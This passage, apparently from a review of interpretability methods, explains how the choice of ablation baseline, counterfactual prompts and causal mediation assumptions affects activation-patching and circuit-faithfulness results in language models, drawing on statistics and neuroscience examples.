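| Component | Zero | Mean | Resample | Optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 5 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
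| 0 on 90% of inputs, 10 on 10% | 10% | 90% | 18% | 10% |

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes two ways a replacement can harm the output. In deletion, the network loses information it needs. In spoofing, it receives false information, because the new value either makes it process the input as a different one or is inconsistent with the other activations. In the second row of the table, an activation of 1 has the same effect as the signal that normally occurs on 10% of inputs, rather than marking information as missing.

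The attribution researchers' idea of keeping inputs realistic is hard to apply when changing individual neurons. Li and Janson point out that a neuron's activation can usually be predicted almost exactly from the others in its layer, so changing one neuron alone nearly always creates a combination of activations that no real input would produce.

### Noise or another landmark

In activation patching, the researcher has to choose how to corrupt the prompt. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared two common ways. To find where a model stores the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, the researcher can either add random noise to the vectors for "Eiffel Tower" or replace the words with "Colosseum". The researcher then patches the original activations back in, one part of the model at a time, to see which parts restore the answer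 "Paris".

The 2022 ROME paper had used noise and concluded that facts are concentrated in the early and middle MLP layers, the parts of a language model that process each word position separately. Zhang and Nanda repeated the experiment in GPT-2 XL on 145 pairs of prompts. They found a clear peak around layer 16 with noise, but the peak was barely visible with replaced words. Across different settings, the peak was two to five times higher with noise.

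They also tried both methods on the indirect object identification task. Given "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", the model should continue with "Mary". Other researchers had already worked out by hand which attention heads in GPT-2 small do this. Noise and word replacement picked out different subsets of these heads. With noise, one early head also appeared to hurt the model's performance, although there was good evidence that it helps by signalling that a name has occurred twice.

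Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise gives the model inputs unlike any it has learned to handle, which disrupts its normal mechanisms. One early attention head, which receives the noisy vectors directly, largely lost its usual attention pattern. They call the evidence tentative and recommend replacing words instead of adding noise. They don't claim that results obtained with noise are illusions. In some arithmetic tasks, word replacement gave the sharper peaks.

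### One circuit, many scores

The circuit for "John" and "Mary" is a good test of how much ablation methods matter, because so many researchers have studied it. Its discoverers reported that it recovers 87% of the full model's performance. They measured performance by the logit difference, the gap between the model's scores for the right name and the wrong name before it turns them into probabilities:

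faithfulness = 100% × (logit difference of the circuit alone) / (logit difference of the full model).

To isolate the circuit, its discoverers ablated everything outside it with average activations from similar sentences containing three different names. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, tested the same circuit with other ablation methods. Ablating connections between components, instead of whole components, raised the score substantially. With the word positions specified by the circuit, the median score was well over 100%, even though this version best matches the discoverers' hypothesis. Scores were lower with resampled activations than with averages, and lower when ablating at every word position than with the specified positions. Some combinations gave scores below 0%, which means the circuit gave the wrong name a higher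 probability than the correct one.

The score also depended on the order of the arithmetic. The circuit's discoverers averaged the logit differences over all prompts and then calculated the percentage. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first and then averaging gives much higher results, because a few prompts dominate the average. If the full model prefers the right name by a logit difference of only 0.01 and the circuit alone prefers it by 2, that prompt scores 20,000%. Miller and colleagues found outliers in the tens of thousands of percent. The circuit therefore matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts.

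Their most informative experiment used a tiny transformer that was compiled from a program instead of trained, so its algorithm was known exactly. For each position in a text, the model outputs the proportion of letters so far that are "x". One of its connections carries only information about position, which is the same for every text. This connection has to be in the circuit under zero ablation, which removes the information, but can be left out under resample ablation, which replaces the information with an identical copy.

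An earlier study tested search algorithms that used or approximated resample ablation, but judged them against the circuit required by zero ablation, and they seemed to miss part of it. When Miller and colleagues judged them against the circuit required by resample ablation instead, and made all the algorithms work on connections, all three recovered it perfectly. It makes little sense to ask for the best circuit for a set of prompts without saying how the rest of the model will be ablated. Yet no two of the seven earlier circuit studies that Miller and colleagues compared had used the same method.

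### The most favourable constant

Li and Janson argue that one ablation method is less arbitrary than the others. If importance means how well the model could do without a component, the replacement should carry no information about the input and should otherwise do as little harm as possible. This leads to optimal ablation:

a* = the constant *a* that minimises the average loss between the ablated model and the full model.

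They find the constant by starting at the component's mean and adjusting it step by step. On the task with John and Mary, optimally ablating a typical component had 11% of the effect of zero ablation, 18% of the effect of resampling and 33% of the effect of mean ablation. By their reasoning, the other two-thirds of the mean-ablation effect comes from spoofing, because the optimal constant carries no more information than the mean but does far less damage.

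Optimal ablation by definition does less damage than zero, mean or resample ablation, so only the size of the gap is a finding. A better argument for the method is that its importance scores agree with those from carefully chosen counterfactual prompts, in which random new names replace the originals. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.91, compared with 0.83 for mean ablation and 0.59 for zero ablation.

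For circuits of 1,000 connections, optimal ablation also gave a loss 32% lower than counterfactual prompts did and 62% lower than mean ablation did. It narrowed the gap between the hand-built circuit and those found by an algorithm. Under the other methods, the algorithm could find smaller circuits with about 85% less loss than the hand-built one, but under optimal ablation the best circuit of the same size had only 29% less. Li and Janson take this as evidence that the other methods had unfairly penalised a good circuit.

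The constants that replace components outside the circuit are fitted to improve performance, so they may also make a mediocre circuit look good. Li and Janson acknowledge that their method might activate mechanisms the model didn't previously use for the task, though they think this unlikely when the task is complex. They also accept that there may be no single correct definition of importance.

### Integrated gradients return

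Patching every component separately requires one run of the model for each, which is slow when there are tens of thousands of connections. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from a gradient. If *m* is the measure of the output, *a* the normal activation and *a′* the one from the other prompt, then

effect ≈ (*a′* − *a*) × ∂*m*/∂*a*.

Attribution patching estimates the effect of changing an activation by assuming that the output changes linearly near the activation's normal value. Edge attribution patching, a 2023 version, applies this estimate to connections and keeps those with the largest estimated effects.

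The estimate fails where the function is saturated. Take f(*a*) = 1 − max(0, 1 − *a*) again, but let *a* be an activation that is 2 on the normal prompt and 0 on the other. Patching in the 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0. But the gradient at 2 is zero, so attribution patching estimates the effect as zero and discards the component.

*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) addressed this by adding integrated gradients to edge attribution patching. The method averages the gradient over several steps between the two prompts. In the example, the average gradient is 1/2 and the activation changes by −2, so the estimated effect is −1, which is correct. In the paper's experiments, circuits found this way reproduced the model's behaviour better than those found with a single gradient.

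Interpretability researchers adopted integrated gradients to deal with saturated gradients, but they still had to choose where the path starts. They use the activations from a second prompt as the baseline, so the scores again depend on which prompt is chosen. Suppose two components each have an activation of 1 on the normal prompt, and the output is their product. If both activations are 0 on the second prompt, each component gets half the credit. If only the second component's activation is 0 there, that component gets all the credit. Taking more steps along the path makes each set of scores more precise but doesn't remove the difference between them.

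### Is the baseline a choice of question?

This dependence can be useful, because people often want to know why something happened *rather than something else*, and a baseline can specify the alternative. Sundararajan and Najmi give the example of a rejected loan applicant, who has little use for an explanation based on their age. If the baseline has the same age as the applicant but, say, a different level of education, age gets no credit, and the scores cover only what the applicant can change.

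Counterfactual prompts can do the same for circuits. In one well-known task, the model completes "The conflict started in 1812 and ended in 18" with a plausible year. Researchers compare this prompt with an otherwise identical one whose starting year ends in 01, which makes nearly every completion plausible. The comparison isolates how the model uses the starting year and leaves out how it detects that a year should come next. Miller and colleagues likewise recommend zero ablation for researchers who want the circuit to include the decision to output a name, and mean ablation for those who take that decision for granted.

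The conclusion therefore has to mention the comparison. Suppose a component is active whenever a film review expresses an opinion, good or bad. Patching from "This movie was great" to "This movie was terrible" has no effect through this component, because it is equally active in both. Patching from "great" to "long" might have a large effect. A researcher who used only the first pair could conclude that the component doesn't distinguish praise from criticism, but not that it plays no part in processing sentiment.

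The defence is much weaker for baselines chosen out of habit. Hardly anyone wants to know why a network identified a bird rather than a black rectangle, and a zero activation inside a network often doesn't correspond to any alternative a person could describe.

Good counterfactual prompts are also hard to write. They usually need the same number of tokens (words or pieces of words) as the original, so that each activation has a counterpart. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026), a study of how language models recover from damaged text, therefore uses patching only on prompts with replaced or misspelt words, not on those with missing or added words. For broader behaviours, such as writing a coherent paragraph, a neutral counterpart may not exist. Li and Janson add that a counterfactual prompt can give away information, since it shares most of its words with the original.

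### The warning about baselines in the circuit papers

Li and Janson say that many of today's methods for ablating components, including zero, mean, noise and resample ablation, first appeared in work on the importance of input features, where researchers used them to remove pixels or words. They knowingly built on that work, citing its warnings about unrealistic inputs. However, they cite the 2017 paper on integrated gradients for its use of gradients rather than its advice on baselines, and they don't cite the study by Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee.

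Miller and colleagues cite none of the papers on attribution baselines. They cite the 2022 paper on the John and Mary circuit for the point that zero is an arbitrary value. They conclude that a circuit's score partly reflects the ablation method. Attribution researchers had already found something similar about baselines, so this looks like a rediscovery.

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov took integrated gradients from the attribution literature, which they cited, after attribution patching was already in use. In the 2020 mediation study, which Belinkov co-authored, comparing "nurse" with "man" was part of the method from the start. Researchers in that tradition use the second prompt to define the effect they want to measure, which may explain why they didn't treat it as a baseline that needed justification.

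## Confounding in mediation analysis and what intervention removes

After choosing two conditions to compare, a researcher still has to estimate how much of the difference between them passes through a given mediator. In medicine and psychology this is hard even in a perfectly randomised trial, because a hidden cause may influence both the mediator and the outcome. Interpretability researchers can avoid this form of confounding by setting the mediator themselves, but several other problems still make it hard to infer how a network works from a measured effect.

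### Total, direct and indirect effects

In the example of the drug whose side effect leads patients to take aspirin, let T be 1 for a patient who takes the drug and 0 for one who doesn't. M(t) is the number of aspirin pills the patient would take each day if T = t, and Y(t, m) is the number of days the illness would last if T = t and the patient took m pills a day. Statisticians call these values potential outcomes, because each patient experiences only one value of M and one of Y.

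The total effect of the drug on a patient is

Y(1, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0)).

The indirect effect δ changes only the aspirin, and the direct effect ζ changes only the drug:

δ(t) = Y(t, M(1)) − Y(t, M(0)),

ζ(t) = Y(1, M(t)) − Y(0, M(t)).

Each effect has two versions. For example, δ(0) is the effect of the extra aspirin on a patient who doesn't take the drug, and δ(1) is its effect on a patient who does. The total effect equals both δ(0) + ζ(1) and δ(1) + ζ(0).

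Pearl called these effects "natural" because the mediator always takes a value it would naturally have for that patient. A controlled direct effect, Y(1, m) − Y(0, m), instead fixes the same number of pills for everyone. Nguyen, Schmid and colleagues (2022) point out in *Clarifying causal mediation analysis* that there is no controlled indirect effect. Dividing the total effect into direct and indirect parts therefore requires the natural versions.

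These contain a term such as Y(0, M(1)), the outcome for a patient who doesn't take the drug but takes as much aspirin as they would have if they had taken it. Nobody can observe this outcome, and *Identification, Inference and Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Mediation Effects* (Imai, Keele and Yamamoto, 2010) mentions that some statisticians are uncomfortable with estimating it at all.

### Aspirin that does nothing

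For decades most psychologists estimated indirect effects with a recipe that Baron and Kenny published in 1986. By 2010 it had more than 17,000 citations. Its core is two regressions:

M = α₂ + β₂T + ε₂,

Y = α₃ + β₃T + γM + ε₃.

The coefficient β₂ is the effect of the treatment on the mediator, and γ is supposed to be the effect of the mediator on the outcome. Their product β₂γ is then the indirect effect, and β₃ is the direct effect.

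A hidden common cause can make this completely wrong. Suppose a researcher assigns the drug at random, and the truth is

M = 3 + T + U + E,

Y = 10 + T + U.

U is the unrecorded severity of the illness, and E is chance variation in how much aspirin people take. Both have a variance of 1. The drug makes patients take one more aspirin a day and prolongs the illness by one day. Aspirin has no effect on the illness, because M doesn't appear in the equation for Y.

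Sicker patients take more aspirin and also stay ill longer, so aspirin use and length of illness are correlated within each group. The regression gives γ = 1/2, because severity accounts for half of the variation in aspirin use. It also gives β₂ = 1 and β₃ = 1/2. The researcher would conclude that half of the drug's effect passes through aspirin, when none of it does, and a larger trial would make this estimate more precise without correcting it.

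Randomising the drug guarantees that the total effect of one day is right, but the split between direct and indirect effects may still be wrong. As Nguyen and colleagues explain, the trial doesn't randomise the mediator, so splitting the effect requires assumptions that can't be tested with the data.

### Remedies for the hidden common cause

Imai and colleagues state the required assumption, a version of what statisticians call sequential ignorability, in two parts. With X for the characteristics measured before treatment, and ⊥ for "is independent of", they are

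{Y(t′, m), M(t)} ⊥ T | X,

Y(t′, m) ⊥ M(t) | T = t, X.

The first line means that, among people with the same characteristics, the treatment is as good as random. The second means that, among people with the same characteristics and the same treatment, the mediator is as good as random. A trial can guarantee the first but not the second. In the example, the second line fails because of severity. If the researcher had recorded severity and added it to both regressions, γ would have come out as zero.

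The method also needs positivity, meaning every value of the mediator must be possible in both groups. Measuring more variables doesn't always help. If the drug caused insomnia, and insomnia led patients both to take more aspirin and to stay ill longer, adjusting for insomnia would not be enough without a further assumption.

Since nobody can verify that every common cause is in X, Imai and colleagues recommend a sensitivity analysis. They measure hidden confounding by ρ, the correlation between the errors ε₂ and ε₃, which is zero under sequential ignorability. The data contain no information about ρ, so the researcher calculates the indirect effect for each possible value and reports how far from zero ρ must be to overturn the conclusion. In the aspirin example, the estimate falls from 1/2 at ρ = 0 to zero at ρ = 0.71, the correlation that severity produces.

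They applied this to a 1997 experiment in which 136 students watched a news report that presented a Ku Klux Klan rally either as a matter of free speech or as a threat to public order. The public-order version seemed to lower tolerance for the Klan by making students care more about order. This indirect effect was −0.51 on a seven-point scale, nearly all of the total effect of −0.54. But the experimenters had randomised the broadcast, not the students' attitudes. Conservative students might already care more about public order and also, in some cases, sympathise more with the Klan. That would make ρ positive, whereas the estimated indirect effect stays negative unless ρ is below −0.68. Political ideology therefore can't explain the result away in this manner, although a hidden cause with opposite effects on the two attitudes could.

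The most direct remedy is to randomise the mediator as well. If the researcher randomly assigned the number of pills each patient took, severity would no longer affect that number, and a regression would correctly show that aspirin does nothing. This is often impossible in psychology, where the mediator may be an attitude, which researchers cannot assign.

Even two perfect experiments, one on each step, may not identify the indirect effect. Suppose the drug leads half of the patients to take one more aspirin, but aspirin has no effect on them. The other half take the same number as before, though each aspirin prolongs their illness by a day. The average effect on each step is 1/2, and the product is 1/4, but the indirect effect is zero for every patient.

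### Neurons in place of aspirin

Vig and colleagues applied this framework to language models in 2020, with a change in the text as the treatment and the model's gender bias as the outcome. They measured each effect as a relative change. Replacing "nurse" with "man" made the ratio of "he" to "she" 93.6 times as large, so the total effect was 92.6.

The neuron experiments used 17 sentence templates filled with 169 professions. The attention-head experiments used sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", and changed "she" to "he". The outcome was whether the model continued as if the pronoun referred to the nurse or the farmer.

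The effects were concentrated in a small part of the model. In the smallest standard GPT-2, ten of the 144 attention heads together had the same indirect effect as all 144, and the first six selected were in two neighbouring middle layers. About 4% of the neurons matched the effect of all of them. The same model with random weights had a total effect of 0.12 on the professions, compared with 112 for the trained one, so the bias came from training.

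Vig and colleagues cite the mediation literature widely. Besides the work of Robins and Greenland and of Pearl, they cite a 2003 paper by Robins for the method, and VanderWeele and Vansteelandt on how total effects divide. They also cite a paper by Imai, Keele and Yamamoto and one by Avin, Shpitser and Pearl on the assumptions needed to identify mediation effects from observed data. Daniel Nevo, one of the nine authors, is a statistician at Tel Aviv University, though the paper lists only his university.

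They repeat the warning about confounding when they borrow the method, but they also explain why they don't need the usual assumptions about it. A researcher can run a model on the same sentence under any intervention, whereas epidemiologists see each patient under only one treatment.

Researchers were intervening on neurons before they borrowed mediation analysis. Mueller and colleagues trace the idea, within the current wave of research, to 2017 and 2018, when several groups forced neurons on or off, or changed activations using a probe. Mediation analysis added a precise definition of the effects, and Mueller and colleagues credit the 2020 paper with making the approach more popular.

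### Why patching removes the hidden common cause

Suppose a unit in a language model responds to exclamation marks, and enthusiastic film reviewers use more of them. Across many reviews, the unit's activation will correlate with the model's preference for "great", because the reviewer's enthusiasm influences both. A Baron-Kenny regression on these activations could make the unit look like an important mediator even if no later layer uses it.

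The researcher can run the model twice on the same review, the second time replacing the unit's activation with its value from another review. The words and everything the model has computed from them up to that point are the same in both runs, so the review's enthusiasm can't explain a difference in output. If the output doesn't change, the unit has no effect on it for this review and this replacement value.

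Patching the component's activation from "man" into the run on "nurse" also lets a researcher observe the previously unobservable term, Y(0, M(1)), which is the output of that run. Because the researcher measures the whole effect on one sentence, they can't make the mistake of multiplying averages from different patients.

Imai and colleagues list another assumption, that the outcome depends only on the mediator's value and not on how that value came about. This is doubtful for people, since someone who becomes concerned about public order after a news report may behave differently from someone who was always concerned. The assumption holds exactly in a neural network, because later layers receive only the mediator's value.

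The intervention therefore removes confounding by the hidden common cause, but only when estimating the effect of that intervention. The size of the effect still depends on the value the researcher inserts, and the effect's interpretation depends on the prompts and the rest of the network.

### Prompts that differ in too much

A badly chosen pair of prompts can confound the result even when the experimenter sets a component's activation by hand. Replacing "nurse" with "man" changes the gender but also removes the profession. A component that responds to professions would have different activations on the two prompts, so patching it might change the output for reasons that have little to do with gender. Changing "she" to "he" in an otherwise identical sentence isolates gender better.

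The measured outcome can be ambiguous too. Vig and colleagues also tested the gender-neutral "they", but couldn't distinguish its singular use from its plural use, as in "The accountant said that they need to pay taxes".

*Removing Spurious Correlation from Neural Network Interpretations* (Fotouhi, Bahadori and colleagues, December 2024) raised the same concern about toxic language. Some topics, such as politics, attract more toxic language than others, so a search for the components responsible for toxicity might find components that respond to politics.

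The researchers asked two language models, Bloomz and Phi-3-mini, to complete prompts from a standard collection. GPT-4 labelled 7.5% of Bloomz's responses and 5.2% of Phi-3-mini's as toxic. An algorithm sorted the prompts into three topics, and the researchers estimated how much of the toxicity passed through each MLP, with and without an adjustment for topic. After the adjustment, the effect was spread more evenly over the MLPs, especially in Bloomz, which would make it harder to remove toxicity by switching off a few components.

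Fotouhi and colleagues call their experiments preliminary, with good reason. They ran the models once and reweighted the prompts, as an epidemiologist reweights patients, without patching anything. Reweighting requires positivity, which here means that a prompt must sometimes occur with the activations of another. This hardly ever happens, because a prompt largely determines its own activations. The researchers acknowledge the problem and reduced it by compressing the prompts and activations to 25 numbers each.

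The three topics also differed little in toxicity, from 6.6% to 8.7% in Bloomz and from 4.8% to 5.9% in Phi-3-mini. Adjusting for such small differences should have little effect, so part of the change may come from the estimator. Fotouhi and colleagues leave the obvious test, switching off the components they found, to future work.

The causal diagram draws an arrow directly from topic to the toxicity of the response, but a model receives only the text, so topic can affect the response only through the prompt. The concern about confounding is justified when a researcher compares prompts on different topics. The simplest remedy is then to patch between two prompts on the same topic, one that leads to a toxic response and one that leads to a harmless response.

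### Two pathways that do the same job

Even with perfectly matched prompts, patching can produce contradictory results about the same component. Suppose an input X is 0 or 1, two components A and B both copy it, and the output is Y = A OR B. Patching A = 1 from the X = 1 run into the X = 0 run changes the output from 0 to 1, so A seems to carry the whole effect. But setting A to 0 in the X = 1 run doesn't change the output, because B is still 1, so A seems irrelevant.

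Both results are correct. They are the two indirect effects that Robins and Greenland distinguished in 1992. In Robins's terms, δ(0) is the pure indirect effect and δ(1) the total indirect effect.

| Network | δ(0): patch in A = 1 when X = 0 | δ(1): set A to 0 when X = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Y = A | 1 | 1 |
| Y = A or B | 1 | 0 |
| Y = A and B | 0 | 1 |

The table gives each effect as the drop in output from A = 1 to A = 0. In the "or" network, the pure indirect effects through A and B add up to 2, although the total effect of X is only 1. In the "and" network, they add up to 0.

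Vig and colleagues measured only the pure version, because they always started from the original sentence. In the smallest standard GPT-2, the indirect effects of single neurons added up to 4.0, but changing all neurons together had an effect of 112.3. They concluded that neurons reinforce one another, roughly as in the "and" network.

Part of this could come from measuring effects as ratios. If ten neurons independently raised the ratio of "he" to "she" by 60% each, their separate effects would add up to 6, while their joint effect would be 1.6¹⁰ − 1, or about 109. But Vig and colleagues report that their results held under other measures of bias, so the use of ratios may not be the whole explanation.

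Mediation analysts deal with this by adding the product of treatment and mediator to the regression:

Y = α₃ + β₃T + γM + κTM.

The indirect effect is then β₂(γ + tκ), which differs between t = 0 and t = 1 unless κ or β₂ is zero. In the "or" network, Y = T + M − TM, where M is A and the direct path runs through B. In the news experiment, the two indirect effects were −0.57 and −0.45, which did not differ significantly. A researcher studying a network has an easier task because they can patch in both directions.

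*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* uses the philosophers' term "overdetermination" for redundant pathways and argues that large networks often have them. To deal with them, it proposes intervening in more ways.

Hu and colleagues describe an example from neuroscience. While a mouse waits to make a movement, both halves of its frontal cortex show activity that predicts the movement. When researchers briefly silenced one half, its activity soon recovered. When they silenced both, the activity had not recovered by the end of the wait. Silencing only one half would have hidden how much the other could do.

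In a network, the equivalent is to ablate components together. In the "or" network, ablating A and B at once lowers the output from 1 to 0. But 144 attention heads form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 groups of three, so nobody can test every combination in a large model.

### Self-repair and silenced songbirds

In the "or" network, B behaves the same whether or not A works. Later components in a language model, however, change what they do when they partly compensate for an ablated head. Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda studied this self-repair in 2024 and found that its extent varied between inputs.

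Suppose an attention head adds 2 to the score of the correct name. After a researcher ablates it, a later head adds 1.5 more than before, so the score falls by only 0.5. This drop is the effect of losing the head, but anyone who looks only at the output will underestimate what the head normally contributes. Holding the later head at its original activation makes the score fall by the full 2, though the network would never behave that way on its own.

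Effects along chosen routes like this one are called path-specific effects. Vig and colleagues had already named them a promising next step, citing Avin, Shpitser and Pearl.

A 2015 study of zebra finches by Timothy Otchy and colleagues shows the opposite error. The birds recovered their song after permanent damage to a brain region. Hu and colleagues explain that suddenly silencing the region also disturbs the circuits that normally receive input from it. The immediate effect therefore exaggerates how much the song depends on the region.

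An ablation resembles the sudden silencing because the network was never trained without the component. Its effect combines the loss of the component's function, the disturbance of later components, and any self-repair. The disturbance and the self-repair push the result in opposite directions, so it is hard to predict whether an ablation will overstate or understate the component's role. Retraining the network after an ablation would be closer to observing a bird's recovery, but the researcher would then be studying a different network.

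### Patching along a dormant pathway

Patching a single direction instead of a whole component seems more precise, but it can create an effect that neither pathway has in normal operation. Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues warned of this in 2023. A network with three units is enough to show it. Units 1 and 3 copy the input, unit 2 is always 0, and

output = 2 × unit 2 + unit 3.

Unit 1 doesn't affect the output, and unit 2 would strongly affect it but never varies, so only unit 3 matters in practice. Patching from input 1 into input 0 along the direction (1, 1, 0) treats the first two units as one variable. The activations on the two inputs differ by 1 along unit 1, and the patch spreads this difference equally over units 1 and 2.

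| Run | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Input 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Input 0, patched along (1, 1, 0) | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |

The patch changes the output completely without touching unit 3. It takes information from unit 1, which has no effect on the output, and writes it into unit 2, which is normally inactive. Patching either unit alone would do nothing, since the output doesn't depend on unit 1 and the value of unit 2 is 0 on both inputs.

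The intervention has no hidden confounder and its effect on the output is real, but the conclusion that the network normally represents the input along this direction is false. This error is most likely when an algorithm searches for the direction with the largest patching effect, because it can find such combinations whenever they exist. In the film-review study, for example, the direction optimised for patching reversed far more predictions than the probe's direction did, but this larger effect alone doesn't show that the model normally uses the optimised direction.

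A natural check is to patch only the part of the direction that can affect later layers. Here that part is unit 2 alone, and the effect disappears.

Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under the definition used by Makelov's group. They also argued that the illusions found in real models were artefacts of how Makelov's group had trained and evaluated the directions. The two positions may be closer than they sound, since Atticus Geiger co-wrote both the reply and the 2024 conference version of Makelov's paper. Neither side disputes the arithmetic of the small example, but they disagree about how often such cases occur and how to recognise them.

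### Finding a fact and editing it

The ROME paper used patching to locate facts in certain layers, then changed facts by editing the weights of one of those layers. The success of the edits seemed to confirm that the facts were there.

Peter Hase and colleagues tested this reasoning in 2023. For many facts, they compared the size of the patching effect at a layer with how well an edit to that layer worked, and found almost no relationship. Once they knew which layer had been edited, the patching result barely improved their predictions of the edit's success. Edits often worked in layers where patching had not located the fact.

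The three-unit network suggests how this can happen. Unit 2 has an indirect effect of zero because it doesn't vary with the input, but changing the weights that lead into it could still make the network output any number. An edit can work anywhere that it can influence the output, even if the information doesn't normally pass through there.

The patching results may still correctly identify where the information passes, but they don't show where to edit. A successful edit is also weak evidence that the fact was stored in the layer that was edited. Makelov et al. related this to their own finding, since an edit can act through a normally dormant pathway.

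### Do researchers state their assumptions?

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, argue that interpretability papers make causal claims without stating the assumptions those claims depend on. They point out that economics papers claiming a causal effect normally state their assumptions near the beginning. They list three assumptions for activation patching: that the patched components account for all causal pathways, that patching doesn't activate a parallel pathway, and that the output measure captures the behaviour of interest.

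A May 2026 audit of 30 papers found that none had a dedicated section on identification assumptions. By its count, between 19 and 26 of them presented a measure such as a circuit's faithfulness as if it established the causal claim, depending on how disagreements between the two people who coded the papers were settled.

The figure of 0 out of 30 is much weaker evidence than it sounds, because the coders worked from titles, abstracts and publication details, which can't show whether the main text has a dedicated section. A smaller audit of ten papers searched the main texts and also found no dedicated section, but six of the ten discussed assumptions at least partly. One person coded these ten. Lin and Liu chose the papers deliberately, so neither figure is an estimate for the whole field.

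The two coders also agreed little on the most important measure, how far a paper disclosed its assumptions. Cohen's kappa was 0.26, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Lin and Liu take this as a sign that papers state their assumptions unclearly, but it could equally mean that the coding rules were unclear or that abstracts contain too little information.

Requiring a dedicated section is a demanding criterion. The 2020 mediation study doesn't have one either, although it cites the relevant assumptions and explains in its final discussion why they aren't needed.

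In *Beyond Surface Structure*, Han, Xu and colleagues (2024) asked whether language models respond to the meaning of a question or to its form. Their mediator is the question's surface form, not a model component. They do state the assumptions their analysis requires, which are positivity, consistency and sequential ignorability, and say that all three hold.

Han and colleagues rely more on assumptions about confounding because they can't set their mediator freely. Changing the meaning of "What is 50 times 20?" always changes its form as well, so they compare two damaged versions. Hiding the number 50 makes the question unanswerable, while hiding the word "is" leaves it answerable. They subtract the share of answers that change when "is" is hidden from the share that change when 50 is hidden. The result measures the effect of meaning only if both versions damage the form equally, and patching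 can't remove the need for that assumption.

### An identified effect and an unidentified mechanism

Statisticians call an effect identified if, under stated assumptions, the observable data determine its value. The indirect effect of any network component on any prompt meets this standard, because a researcher with full access to the network can compute it by running the network again. The effect is the measured change in the output, so computing it requires no assumption about parallel pathways. Lin and Liu's complaint therefore doesn't apply to the effect itself, and Vig and colleagues were right to leave out sequential ignorability.

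The assumptions on Lin and Liu's list become necessary when the researcher explains how the network produces the behaviour. Patching in A = 1 at X = 0 gives an effect of exactly 1 in the network Y = A and in the network Y = A or B. The effect is fully identified in both networks, but the researcher can't use it to distinguish them.

The two halves of this argument are easy to confuse because both are stated in causal language. An intervention can show that "A affects the output", but "the network uses A to compute the output" is true only if alternative explanations, which the researcher may not have tested, are false. One more run, with X = 1 and A set to 0, is enough to distinguish the two networks here. A real model has far more alternatives, and some are hard to imagine in advance.

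Hu and colleagues recommend that researchers state which operation they think a component performs and predict what else should follow, such as which later quantities should change after an intervention and which should not. If a head copies a name, for example, patching in a different name should raise the new name's score in particular. If patching only lowers the original name's score, the head affects the output, but there is no evidence yet that it copies anything.
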